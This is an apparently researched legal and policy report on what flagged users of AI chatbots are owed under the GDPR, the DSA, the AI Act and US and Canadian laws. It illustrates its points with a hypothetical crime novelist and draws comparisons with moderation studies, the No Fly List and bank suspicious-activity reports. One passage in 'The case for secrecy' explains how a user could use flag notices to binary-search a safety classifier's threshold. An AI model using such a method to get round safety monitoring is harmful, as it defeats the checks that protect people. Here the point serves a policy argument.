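The duty may not always extend to the police. The GDPR excludes public authorities from its definition of "recipient" when they receive data for a particular inquiry under EU or national law. A police force that demands records during an investigation could fall within this exclusion. The company has a weaker case for relying on the exclusion when it sends the police an unsolicited referral.

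### Notes about mental health

Health data gets extra protection under Article 9 of the GDPR, and a company's guess about someone's health can count as health data. In 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that the protection for sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct. In 2024, in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), it held that customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even though the customers might have bought them for someone else.

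A safety summary suggesting that a user may be suicidal is therefore probably health data, even if the system misread a song lyric. The same applies to a score for possible psychosis. A note that the novelist asks about poisons isn't obviously about her health, but a record of her question about heart medication could contain health data about her father.

A company needs a specific exception to use health data. Explicit consent is one, but some users at risk would refuse it. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, so it is more likely to cover an unconscious patient than someone typing to ChatGPT. A third exception, for substantial public interests, requires a basis in EU or national law.

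A strict reading of these rules could prevent a company from keeping notes that might help it stop a suicide. A statute that allowed such notes, with limits on their use and a right to correct them, would be better than leaving companies to stretch the existing exceptions to cover them.

### When software alone decides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Companies can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must offer human intervention and let the person give their side and contest the decision. These safeguards come close to due process, but they apply only to decisions that are fully automated and have significant effects.

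**Who made the decision?** In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a woman was unable to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it worked, but kept the weight of each factor secret and argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the agency could blame the lender, and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. (A companion ruling, C-26/22, dealt with how long SCHUFA could keep certain records.)

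The same gap could arise if Microsoft's software reported the novelist to her publisher as "potentially abusive" and the publisher blocked her on that basis. Under *SCHUFA*, the software's assessment might count as the decision. The ruling's scope is uncertain even for credit scores. Reed Smith describes a "clash of courts" in Germany over the line between profiling and automated decision-making.

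Human involvement in a decision has to be real. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud were entitled to an explanation. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it hadn't shown their role to be much more than symbolic. In a parallel case against the ride-hailing company Ola, drivers won access to information about the fraud probability scores that its software gave them. These scores closely resemble a chatbot flag, since both estimate misconduct from patterns of behaviour.

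In Mekić's case, X argued instead that the decision wasn't fully automated because people had set the parameters of its detection software. Rechtbank Amsterdam rejected this, reasoning that human involvement began only when someone with the power to change the decision reviewed it and considered all the relevant data.

OpenAI says that when an account is flagged for violence, trained staff review it in context, so many of its bans probably fall outside Article 22. This would change if reviewers had so many cases that they approved nearly everything the classifier sent them. Safety summaries, age estimates and account-wide checks look much more automated.

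Under the European guidelines, whether a decision has a significant effect depends on whether it could substantially affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have lasting effects, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. The Amsterdam court found that X's restriction of Mekić's account met this standard, partly because he used the account professionally and became harder to find. The court also considered the possible consequences of X reporting him to NCMEC, including trouble entering the United States, although it had no proof that X had done so.

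That is a generous approach, and a higher court may not follow it. If other courts do, a flag for violence would often be significant because it could lead to a police referral. A ban that locked the novelist out of years of research would probably also qualify. A safety summary that made a few answers vaguer probably would not, unless it lasted a long time or affected something as important as her question about her father's medication.

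If a decision is found to affect a user significantly, the company also has to tell the user about it without being asked. In ordinary access cases, the user has to suspect something and ask. The Amsterdam court held that X should have told Mekić about the restriction when imposing it, so that he could object. A court in Ghent also found that Meta had broken the GDPR by not informing a user about automated decisions behind a hidden restriction, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*.

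The companies' policies give users little help. OpenAI's European policy omits Article 22 from its list of rights, though the right still applies. In its older policy, Anthropic says it makes no solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. If Anthropic automatically deactivates the accounts of suspected minors, as Gizmodo reported, that statement is true only if a person meaningfully reviews each case or if losing access to Claude isn't significant. After the Mekić ruling, it looks hard to argue that the loss isn't significant for an adult who works with Claude every day.

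**What must the company explain?** In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the system had used and how, in terms she could understand. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not.

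If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

### What companies can hold back

The appeal in Mekić's case shows how a court can make that decision. X had released his Guano entries heavily redacted, citing trade secrets about its moderation, spam filters and advertising. As ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains, the judges read the full version and considered each part separately. X couldn't show how revealing content labels to this user would help anyone get around its systems. Other labels revealed little about the underlying software, and some were out of date.

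X was allowed to hide employees' names and the exact times of automated actions. The times could show bot operators how quickly X's systems react, so Mekić got only the dates. According to *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an opinion by Irion, Leerssen and Metikos on the appeal, the log would show malicious users the outcomes of moderation but not directly reveal the logic behind them. This distinction helps explain the result.

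That distinction is less reassuring for safety summaries about violence, where learning that a note exists can tip off someone planning an attack. OpenAI could probably explain that risk more concretely than X explained the risk of revealing a label, but it would still have to do so for the particular user. The argument wouldn't work for a novelist whom OpenAI's reviewers had cleared.

After the ruling, the responsible state secretary, van Bruggen, told the Dutch parliament that companies can successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances (*Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, 2026). But she also saw the ruling as an application of existing law to one set of facts. Other courts have sided with companies. Another Dutch appeal court let trade secrets limit what a person could learn about who had received their data (ICTRecht, *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog*, 2025).

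Companies can also withhold information to protect other people. If an ex-partner had reported the novelist as a stalker, OpenAI could remove details that would identify or endanger the ex-partner, but should usually release the rest.

Article 23 of the GDPR lets the EU and its member states pass laws that allow companies to withhold data when disclosure would hinder a criminal investigation. A company that withholds data for this reason needs such a law to cover its case, and a statement in its privacy policy is not enough. The reason for secrecy may no longer apply once the police have finished investigating.

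Finally, a company can refuse an abusive request. In March 2026, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a man in Austria who had signed up to a German optician's newsletter and then asked for his data. It held that a company can refuse even a first request if the person made it to generate a compensation claim, according to Goodwin's *Weaponising Access Rights* (2026). In Mekić's case, X had hinted at a bad motive by pointing out that he was a journalist who studied automated decisions, but the Amsterdam court held that this didn't make his request abusive. A novelist who wants her data to appeal a ban should be even less likely to have her request judged abusive.

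### The United Kingdom, California and Canada

The UK kept most of the GDPR after Brexit but loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies can now make significant decisions by software alone in most circumstances, as long as they tell the person and let her respond, get human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A flagged user in Britain loses little from this change, because she needs notice and a review more than a ban on automation. She still has to show that the decision was significant.

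California residents can ask large companies for their personal information and have it corrected or deleted. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right of access includes inferences a company has made internally, though the company doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. This should cover a guess that someone is under 18 or dangerous. If a company refuses to correct health information, the person can add a statement of up to 250 words for each disputed item. Companies can refuse to delete data they need for security, which gives OpenAI and Anthropic a strong argument for keeping many flags.

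California's new rules on automated decisions are narrower than the GDPR. From January 2027, companies that already use automated decision systems must give notice, explain decisions and, in many cases, let people opt out. But the rules cover only decisions about things such as loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. They don't cover losing access to a chatbot, so they don't apply to most flags, even those no person ever checks.

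Canada's federal privacy law lets people access their data and challenge its accuracy. If the company and the person can't agree, the company must record the disagreement and, where appropriate, tell others who have access to the data. This suits suspicions particularly well, because OpenAI wouldn't have to accept that the novelist is harmless, but anyone who later received the note could learn that she disputes it.

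Quebec's law goes further. Since September 2023, companies have had to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated. On request, they must disclose the personal information used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision, and the person can put their case to an employee who can review it. Unlike Article 22, the rule doesn't require a significant effect, so it could cover a smaller restriction, such as slower answers caused by an automated account-wide check. A company might argue, though, that a safety summary only informs an answer and isn't a decision.

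### The proposal to amend the GDPR

Some of these European rights may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. It would narrow the definition of personal data and, according to Matheson's *World Data Protection Day 2026* (2026), clarify when a company can refuse an access request as "excessive" or charge for it. The proposal would also make it easier to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made the decision. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the EU's data protection authorities had serious concerns about parts of the package.

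The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has resisted some of this. Its first draft appeared to remove the changes to Article 22 and to the definition of personal data, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes.

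The definition of personal data matters for flags because companies often store safety data under codes. The older Anthropic policy said the company separated flagged content from user IDs before training its models on it, but might reconnect the two to enforce its rules. Data that a company can reconnect to a user should remain personal data. A narrower definition is more likely to exclude a safety identifier, because the company that holds the code may be unable to name the person.

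The European Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only then (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Members have many amendments to settle first. noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts of the proposal. Until the two institutions agree, the current GDPR applies.

The Commission wants companies to be able to refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers, and that a study by the European Trade Union Institute found the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. The novelist would request her data mainly to get her account back. If a company could call that an abuse, she would lose access to evidence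 she needed for an appeal.

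## What do platform and AI laws add?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) contains most of the procedure a flagged user would want: reasons for a restriction, a complaint process that isn't fully automated, and an independent body to hear disputes. But lawmakers wrote it mainly for services where people publish things, such as social networks, and it is unclear how much of it covers private conversations with an assistant. The EU's AI Act and recent US state laws offer flagged users even less, and several laws give companies reasons to flag more people.

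### From written reasons to an outside review

Suppose the crime novelist, who lives in the EU, posts a chapter on a large social network, and the network suspends her account because its software misclassifies the chapter as instructions on poisoning. Article 17 of the DSA requires the network to send her a "clear and specific statement of reasons" by the day the suspension starts. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, the statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule she supposedly broke, any use of automation, how she can challenge the decision and, where relevant, how long the suspension will last.

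The duty also covers less obvious restrictions, such as making a post harder to find. It has exceptions for spam, for official orders and for users whose contact details the company doesn't have, but none for users who might be dangerous. The company only has to be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, so it could probably leave out details that would help someone evade its software, but it could not keep the restriction itself secret.

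Under Article 20, the novelist then has at least six months to complain to the network, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and the network can't leave it entirely to software. The network must reverse the suspension if her complaint shows that the chapter was allowed or that her conduct didn't justify the penalty. The article requires a "timely" answer but sets no specific deadline, and it doesn't require the network to use a different reviewer from the one who suspended her.

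Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. She can choose the body, and its members' pay can't depend on who wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. She pays a nominal fee at most, and if she loses she doesn't have to cover the network's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith. The main weakness is that the network doesn't have to obey the decision, although she can still go to court.

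A complaint system may help few people. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026) cites a study in which the success rate of internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. However, those complaints came from people who wanted illegal content removed, not from suspended users.

Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post "manifestly illegal content", but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. Platforms must consider how many illegal items the user posted, what share of the user's posts these made up, how serious they were and, if possible, what the user intended. They must also explain in their terms how they set the length of a suspension.

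Asking about poisons isn't manifestly illegal, so Article 23 wouldn't apply to the novelist, but it would still be a good model for AI companies. Thirty questions about poisons mean something different among 3,000 messages about a novel than among 40 messages in total. A published rule on duration would also improve on Anthropic's undefined "period of no or few violations".

Two broader duties apply even to services that don't store users' content. Article 14 in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* requires companies to enforce their terms proportionately and with regard for users' fundamental rights. Article 15 requires yearly reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation tools. These indicators could help outsiders, but an error rate per message wouldn't show how many people have a mistaken flag on their account.

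### Which parts of an assistant does the DSA cover?

The duty to give reasons applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide and ask them to store. The duties on complaints, outside dispute settlement and repeat offenders apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also make that information public. Most small companies are exempt from the platform duties.

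Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT hosts its users' prompts. People don't use ChatGPT mainly to store text, but they do continue old chats, which requires OpenAI to store them. An earlier paper by Hacker and colleagues reached a different conclusion about such models because the model, not the user, produces the text. Both papers could be partly right. ChatGPT's answers may fall outside the definition of hosting while the novelist's questions, which got her flagged, fall inside it.

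Even if ChatGPT hosts a user's prompts, private chats don't make it an online platform, because the public can't see them. Lorente and Gardhouse think that chats shared through a link don't make it one either, since ChatGPT has no public directory where strangers could find them. They think that public custom GPTs do. These are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files and publish for others to use.

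The novelist's rights could therefore depend on where she wrote about poisons. If OpenAI banned her over a public custom GPT that helps writers plan fictional murders, she would have a good claim to reasons, an internal complaint and an outside review. If it banned her over private chats, she might be entitled only to reasons, or to nothing if her prompts don't count as hosted. The difference is hard to justify, because she would lose the same account either way.

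The companies' own reports don't settle the question. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, its search feature, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. It says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 but doesn't specify which ones. It also counts some warnings as suspensions, so its suspension figures don't show how many people lost access.

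Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) takes the narrower view that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the DSA. Its overview doesn't list them, though it mentions blocking web addresses in search and taking action against accounts. A banned Claude user in the EU can't tell from this whether Anthropic accepts that she has rights under the law. Anthropic could easily tell her in the ban notice.

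Some flags would fall outside Article 17 even if it covered every chat. The article applies when a company restricts someone because information they provided was illegal or broke its terms. Neither ChatGPT's age estimate nor a safety summary is a finding that someone broke a rule. A summary that makes answers vaguer may not even count as a restriction, since the law refers to suspending or ending a service "in whole or in part". Article 17 fits Anthropic's enhanced safety filters better, because they respond to repeated violations and can block messages that would otherwise pass.

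### What ChatGPT's new status changes

On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which puts it in the DSA's most heavily regulated tier. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 185.6 million in the six months to 30 September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier.

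The new duties concern risks to society, not individual complaints. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, children, elections, public security and users' well-being. It must do this every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks, as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains. Extending safety summaries to biology might require such an assessment, but the novelist still wouldn't gain a right to see her own summary.

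It is also uncertain whether the new duties apply to ordinary chats. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and much of what people do with it involves no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as one of the search engine's "related systems", which OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. In *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)*, DuckDuckGo counts queries to its own chatbot, Duck.ai, only if they involve a web search.

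If the designation covers the chat function, it could help researchers find out how often flags are wrong. Researchers vetted by regulators can request data from the largest services to study systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They could ask OpenAI how many flags its reviewers dismiss, broken down by language or type of danger. OpenAI could object on grounds of confidentiality and trade secrets, but such totals reveal little about any user or how to evade a classifier.

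### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act mainly regulates AI systems according to their intended use. Its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part.

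Article 86 gives the novelist no right to an explanation of her ban, however much work she loses, because the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III don't include decisions about who may use a chatbot. The list covers areas such as education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing and migration.

The list of high-risk systems includes those that recognise emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A system that infers distress could therefore be high-risk if it relies on how a user sounds, but not if it relies on typed messages. If police ran a referral from OpenAI through their own software for predicting reoffending, the person referred might be able to request an explanation from the police, subject to exceptions for investigations.

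AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that organisations could avoid Article 86 by arguing that their system falls under an exception to the high-risk category. This concern is reasonable in general but matters less for flags, because those exceptions don't apply to systems that profile people. The more serious problem is that most chatbot flags aren't on the list of high-risk uses.

The high-risk rules have also been slow to arrive. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation in a section on remedies, within the chapter on market surveillance, and not with the high-risk duties themselves, so it is debatable whether people have to wait for those dates to use it. (This amendment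 is separate from the proposal to change the GDPR, despite the shared name.)

### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act looks more promising for the novelist. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess or predict someone's risk of committing a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

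The ban's wording covers private companies as well as the police. But in guidelines issued in February 2025, the Commission interpreted it as applying to companies mainly when they act for the police or have a legal duty to assess people for particular crimes, as banks do for money laundering. It doesn't apply when a company profiles customers to protect its own business and assesses the risk of crime only incidentally. OpenAI could argue that it flags users to keep its service safe. That argument would be weaker if the company routinely scored users in order to report them.

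Whether the ban applies also depends on the basis for the flag. If a user names a victim and describes a plan, the company has more than a profile. The novelist has a better argument, because no crime has taken place and the system would be predicting one from a pattern in her questions. Human review would weaken her case, since the reviewers would presumably consider what she wrote as well as the classifier's score. She could complain to a national regulator, but the ban doesn't give her a right to have the flag removed.

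### What US state laws offer

A Colorado law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, has much of the right procedure, but it doesn't cover the decisions most flagged users face. It applies to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. If an automated system materially influences such a decision and the result is bad for the person, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

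The law's definition of human review would suit an appeal against a chatbot flag very well. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision and the training to do the job. They must also consider the available relevant primary evidence and can't simply default to the system's output. In the novelist's case, the reviewer would have to read her chats and her manuscript, not just the score.

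But the law doesn't cover access to a chatbot, and it expressly excludes content moderation and cybersecurity-related activities. It also doesn't require organisations to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A label such as "possible poisoning risk" is a prediction, so the company could keep it even if the law applied.

The law might help if a flag affected a decision in a covered area. Suppose a publisher in Colorado rejected the novelist for an editing job because Microsoft had reported her as "potentially abusive". She could ask the publisher for an explanation and a review, unless the publisher persuaded the state that the report was part of cybersecurity. She couldn't use the law to make Microsoft remove the label.

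She also couldn't sue under the law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reported in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

The frontier AI laws of California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) concern severe risks from the most advanced models. They require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. They don't require developers to tell users about flags or hear appeals. California can penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, so a company could make an appeals process more enforceable by writing one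 into its framework, though the state, not the user, would decide whether to act.

### Laws that may lead to more flags

Article 18 of the DSA also requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This applies to crimes that have happened, are happening or are "likely to take place". OpenAI's policy refers to an "imminent and credible" risk, so the legal threshold may be lower than OpenAI's.

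If ChatGPT legally counts as hosting its users' prompts, OpenAI may therefore have to report some EU users whom it wouldn't report under its own policy. Article 18 doesn't require OpenAI to tell those users, even later, or to withdraw a report that proves mistaken. The same classification would entitle the novelist to reasons for a ban, but it could also make a police referral more likely.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, though how far this includes general assistants is debatable. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services, and take extra precautions with users they know are minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

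That remedy helps someone whom a chatbot failed to refer to a crisis line, but not someone it wrongly flagged as suicidal, because the law doesn't require operators to correct flags. An operator that wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to detect more people at risk, but little legal reason to check how many it misjudged. However, the law doesn't require a lasting note about each person, so an operator could offer crisis support in the conversation and store nothing about the user.

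In Canada, political pressure changed OpenAI's practice before legislation could. OpenAI set its own criteria for police referrals, so it was able to loosen them within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and nobody had to debate what protections should accompany the change. A law could have required OpenAI to count mistaken referrals or to tell people once the police had cleared them.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. They would require companies to look for signs of extreme emotion and dependence. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Companies would also have to identify suspected minors, switch them to a special mode, and provide a way to appeal. The draft would require more intrusive monitoring than the US state laws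 above, but those laws don't offer an express right to contest an age flag.

The table lists the main duties. For the DSA, the dates are when the duties began to apply generally.

| Law | Duty | Who is covered | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 14 | Enforce terms proportionately | All intermediary services | February 2024 |
| DSA, Article 17 | Give reasons for restrictions | Hosting services; possibly private chats | February 2024 |
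| DSA, Article 18 | Report suspected threats to life or safety | Hosting services | February 2024 |
| DSA, Articles 20 and 21 | Handle complaints; take part in outside reviews | Online platforms; probably public custom GPTs | February 2024 |
| DSA, Article 23 | Warn, then suspend, users who often post clearly illegal content | Online platforms | February 2024 |
| DSA, largest services | Assess and reduce systemic risks; give researchers data | ChatGPT as a search engine; chat function uncertain | By January 2027 |
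| AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | Don't predict crime from profiling alone | Police and some private companies | February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain significant decisions | Organisations using most systems listed in Annex III | Related high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Explain decisions; correct data; offer human review | Organisations making decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare | January 2027, unless a court delays it |
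| California SB 243 | Respond to suicide risk; protect minors | Operators of companion chatbots | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Large frontier developers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Large frontier developers | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus independent audits | Large frontier developers | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
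| China's draft rules | Detect distress and suspected minors; allow appeals over age | Human-like AI services | Draft published December 2025 |

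## How much should a user be told?

A company can usually tell a flagged user what kind of flag is on the account, and roughly what led to it, without giving much help to anyone dangerous. The difficult cases are flags for planned violence, where just knowing about the flag may help the person avoid detection, and flags for suicide risk, where telling the user could itself do harm.

### The case for secrecy

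People can use notices to work out a classifier's threshold. Suppose a classifier scores each message from 0 to 1, and the company tells the user as soon as a message scores too high. A user who can judge roughly how suspicious a message looks could start in the middle of the scale, then try something milder after each notice and something bolder whenever no notice comes. Each attempt halves the remaining range, so ten messages would locate the threshold to within about a thousandth of the scale (1/2^10). Real classifiers are messier, but the risk comes from notices that are fast, specific and frequent. An attacker would learn far less from one notice a month about the whole account.

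A notice can also warn a suspect, who may then destroy evidence, move to another service or act sooner. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's ban showed her that OpenAI had noticed something. If OpenAI had silently flagged her account instead, she might have kept using it, but that would have helped only if someone had acted on what she wrote there.

Disclosing a suicide-risk flag raises a different worry, because the user isn't an adversary. A person who has told ChatGPT that they want to die might feel watched if they learn that it saved a note about this, and might stop talking about it. It is also plausible that they would feel relieved that their distress was noticed.

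### What secrecy costs

Without notice, the crime novelist can't use any of her other rights. She also can't tell whether a vague answer comes from a safety summary, the model's ordinary caution or a gap in its knowledge, so she might suspect a flag when there isn't one.

Some moderation professionals interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) thought social networks tell users too little. One doubted that moderation could be called "successful when most users have no knowledge of it". Another complained that TikTok notifies users that they violated the community guidelines without telling them which rule they broke.

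A company that keeps flags secret also misses complaints it could learn from. If OpenAI told novelists about their flags, it would soon hear that its classifier has trouble with crime fiction.

Whether these harms outweigh the risk of tipping someone off depends on how accurate the flags are. In the earlier invented example, notifying everyone the classifier flagged would inform 11 harmless people for every dangerous person it warned. After human review, dangerous users outnumbered harmless ones, so secrecy is easier to defend once a competent person has reviewed the flag. But bans and police referrals also become likely at that point, so the harmless users who are still flagged have more need to find out eventually.

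### Do explanations change behaviour?

The best-known evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove posts and sometimes explain why. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) compared what users did after removals with and without explanations, in a sample of 32 million posts. Users who got explanations had lower odds of having another post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

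In the MetaFilter thread *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), a Reddit moderator took the effect of explaining every removal to be about 20% fewer future removals, and objected that this wouldn't reduce moderators' workload. An AI company has less reason to worry about workload, since it could automate the explanations.

The study was observational, so it can't establish that the explanations caused the improvement. Another commenter in the thread suggested that moderators may explain themselves mainly when they expect it to go well. Those users might have behaved better anyway. The same doubt applies to a newer study of about 10,000 Reddit users by Shan and Qiu. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) reports that they found fewer violations after removals, and a stronger effect when users received explanations or guidelines.

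A Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues handles this problem better because software chose the treatment according to a comment's score. Facebook either hid the comment without telling anyone or removed it and notified the commenter. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports that removal made commenters less likely to post similar comments, while hiding had no significant effect. But removal is also a harsher penalty than hiding, so the notice may not explain the difference. Grüning and Katsaros's own trials on Nextdoor, with 200,000 users, don't isolate the effect of notice, because they randomised who saw offensive content, not which commenters were told about a penalty.

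Explanations may work less well for serious violations. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit. Longer, more elaborate messages were associated with more repeat violations, and this link was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account issues, such as an account being too new. Reasoned explanations helped when the rule was clear and easy to follow, as with formatting. This partly conflicts with the 2019 study, in which, according to the review *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (Grüning and Kamin, 2025), longer explanations were associated with a larger improvement. Both results are correlational, and moderators may write more to the worst offenders.

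None of these studies tested what happens when someone planning violence learns they have been flagged. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a fall in later removals could also mean users had learned to evade the rules. Someone could die if a poisoner evades detection, which is a far more serious failure than a rude post staying up on Reddit.

The Reddit results also don't measure the main benefit of an explanation for the novelist, which is that she could tell OpenAI about the book. She hasn't broken a rule, so an explanation can't improve her behaviour. Systems that keep records of suspected people are a more relevant comparison for her.

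### What the No Fly List used to conceal

The US government uses its No Fly List to bar people it suspects of links to terrorism from flights to, from, within or over the United States. Travellers who thought they were on the list could apply to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme. Before 2015, they generally received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were listed.

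In *Latif v. Holder*, US citizens and permanent residents who had been unable to board flights challenged this process. Officials had already told some of them that they were on the list, according to the court's *Opinion and Order* (2014), but the redress programme still wouldn't confirm it. The court ruled that the process was unconstitutional and that the government had to give them notice and a meaningful chance to respond.

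Under the revised process, US citizens and permanent residents who are denied boarding and remain on the list after a review can learn their status. They can then request a second letter that gives the criterion the government applied and, where possible, an unclassified summary of the reasons, and they can respond. In its *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2015), the government argued that national security allowed no further disclosure.

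The same court's second *Opinion and Order* (2016) found that the new process met most of the constitutional requirements in principle, but the court was not ready to decide whether the government had followed them adequately for each of the six remaining plaintiffs. In 2019, an appeals court upheld the process in *Kashem v. Barr*.

The old policy of keeping no-fly status secret protected very little, because a suspect could find out by buying a ticket and trying to board. Users can discover a ban from ChatGPT just as easily, but they may not notice a safety summary about them.

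A later case shows why removing someone from a list isn't enough. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, said that FBI agents told him in Sudan that he was on the No Fly List and offered to help get him off it if he became an informant. After he sued, the government took him off the list without explaining why he had been on it, promised not to put him back "based on the currently available information", and argued that the case was over.

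In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let Fikre's No Fly List lawsuit continue. Howe (2024) explains in *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward* that the government had a "formidable burden" to show that it wouldn't repeat the conduct. Its promise didn't rule out listing him again if he did the same things in future. The court didn't decide whether the original listing was lawful. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Alito wrote in a concurrence that the decision should not be read as requiring the government to disclose classified information.

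The novelist could end up in a similar position if OpenAI deleted a note about her without telling her. She would get better answers for a while, but her next chapter on arsenic could bring the note back.

### Why banks can't mention their reports

US banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when they suspect certain crimes, and they may not tell the customer that it exists. This is because disclosure could alert suspects, deter banks from reporting and endanger the people who file the reports, according to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which the Treasury's financial crimes office issued with four banking regulators.

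Secrecy can seriously harm wrongly suspected customers. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2022), a trade publication for bankers, some banks automatically close an account after two reports, and some closures rest on an automated alert that nobody has asked the customer to explain. The article describes customers who were baffled by the decision or couldn't get at their money. Reason's *How To Recover From Debanking* describes Bryan Delaney, a New York bar owner who regularly deposited cash and whose bank closed his accounts and cards in 2023. A bar has an obvious innocent reason to deposit cash, but if the bank had reported him, it could not have told him about the report.

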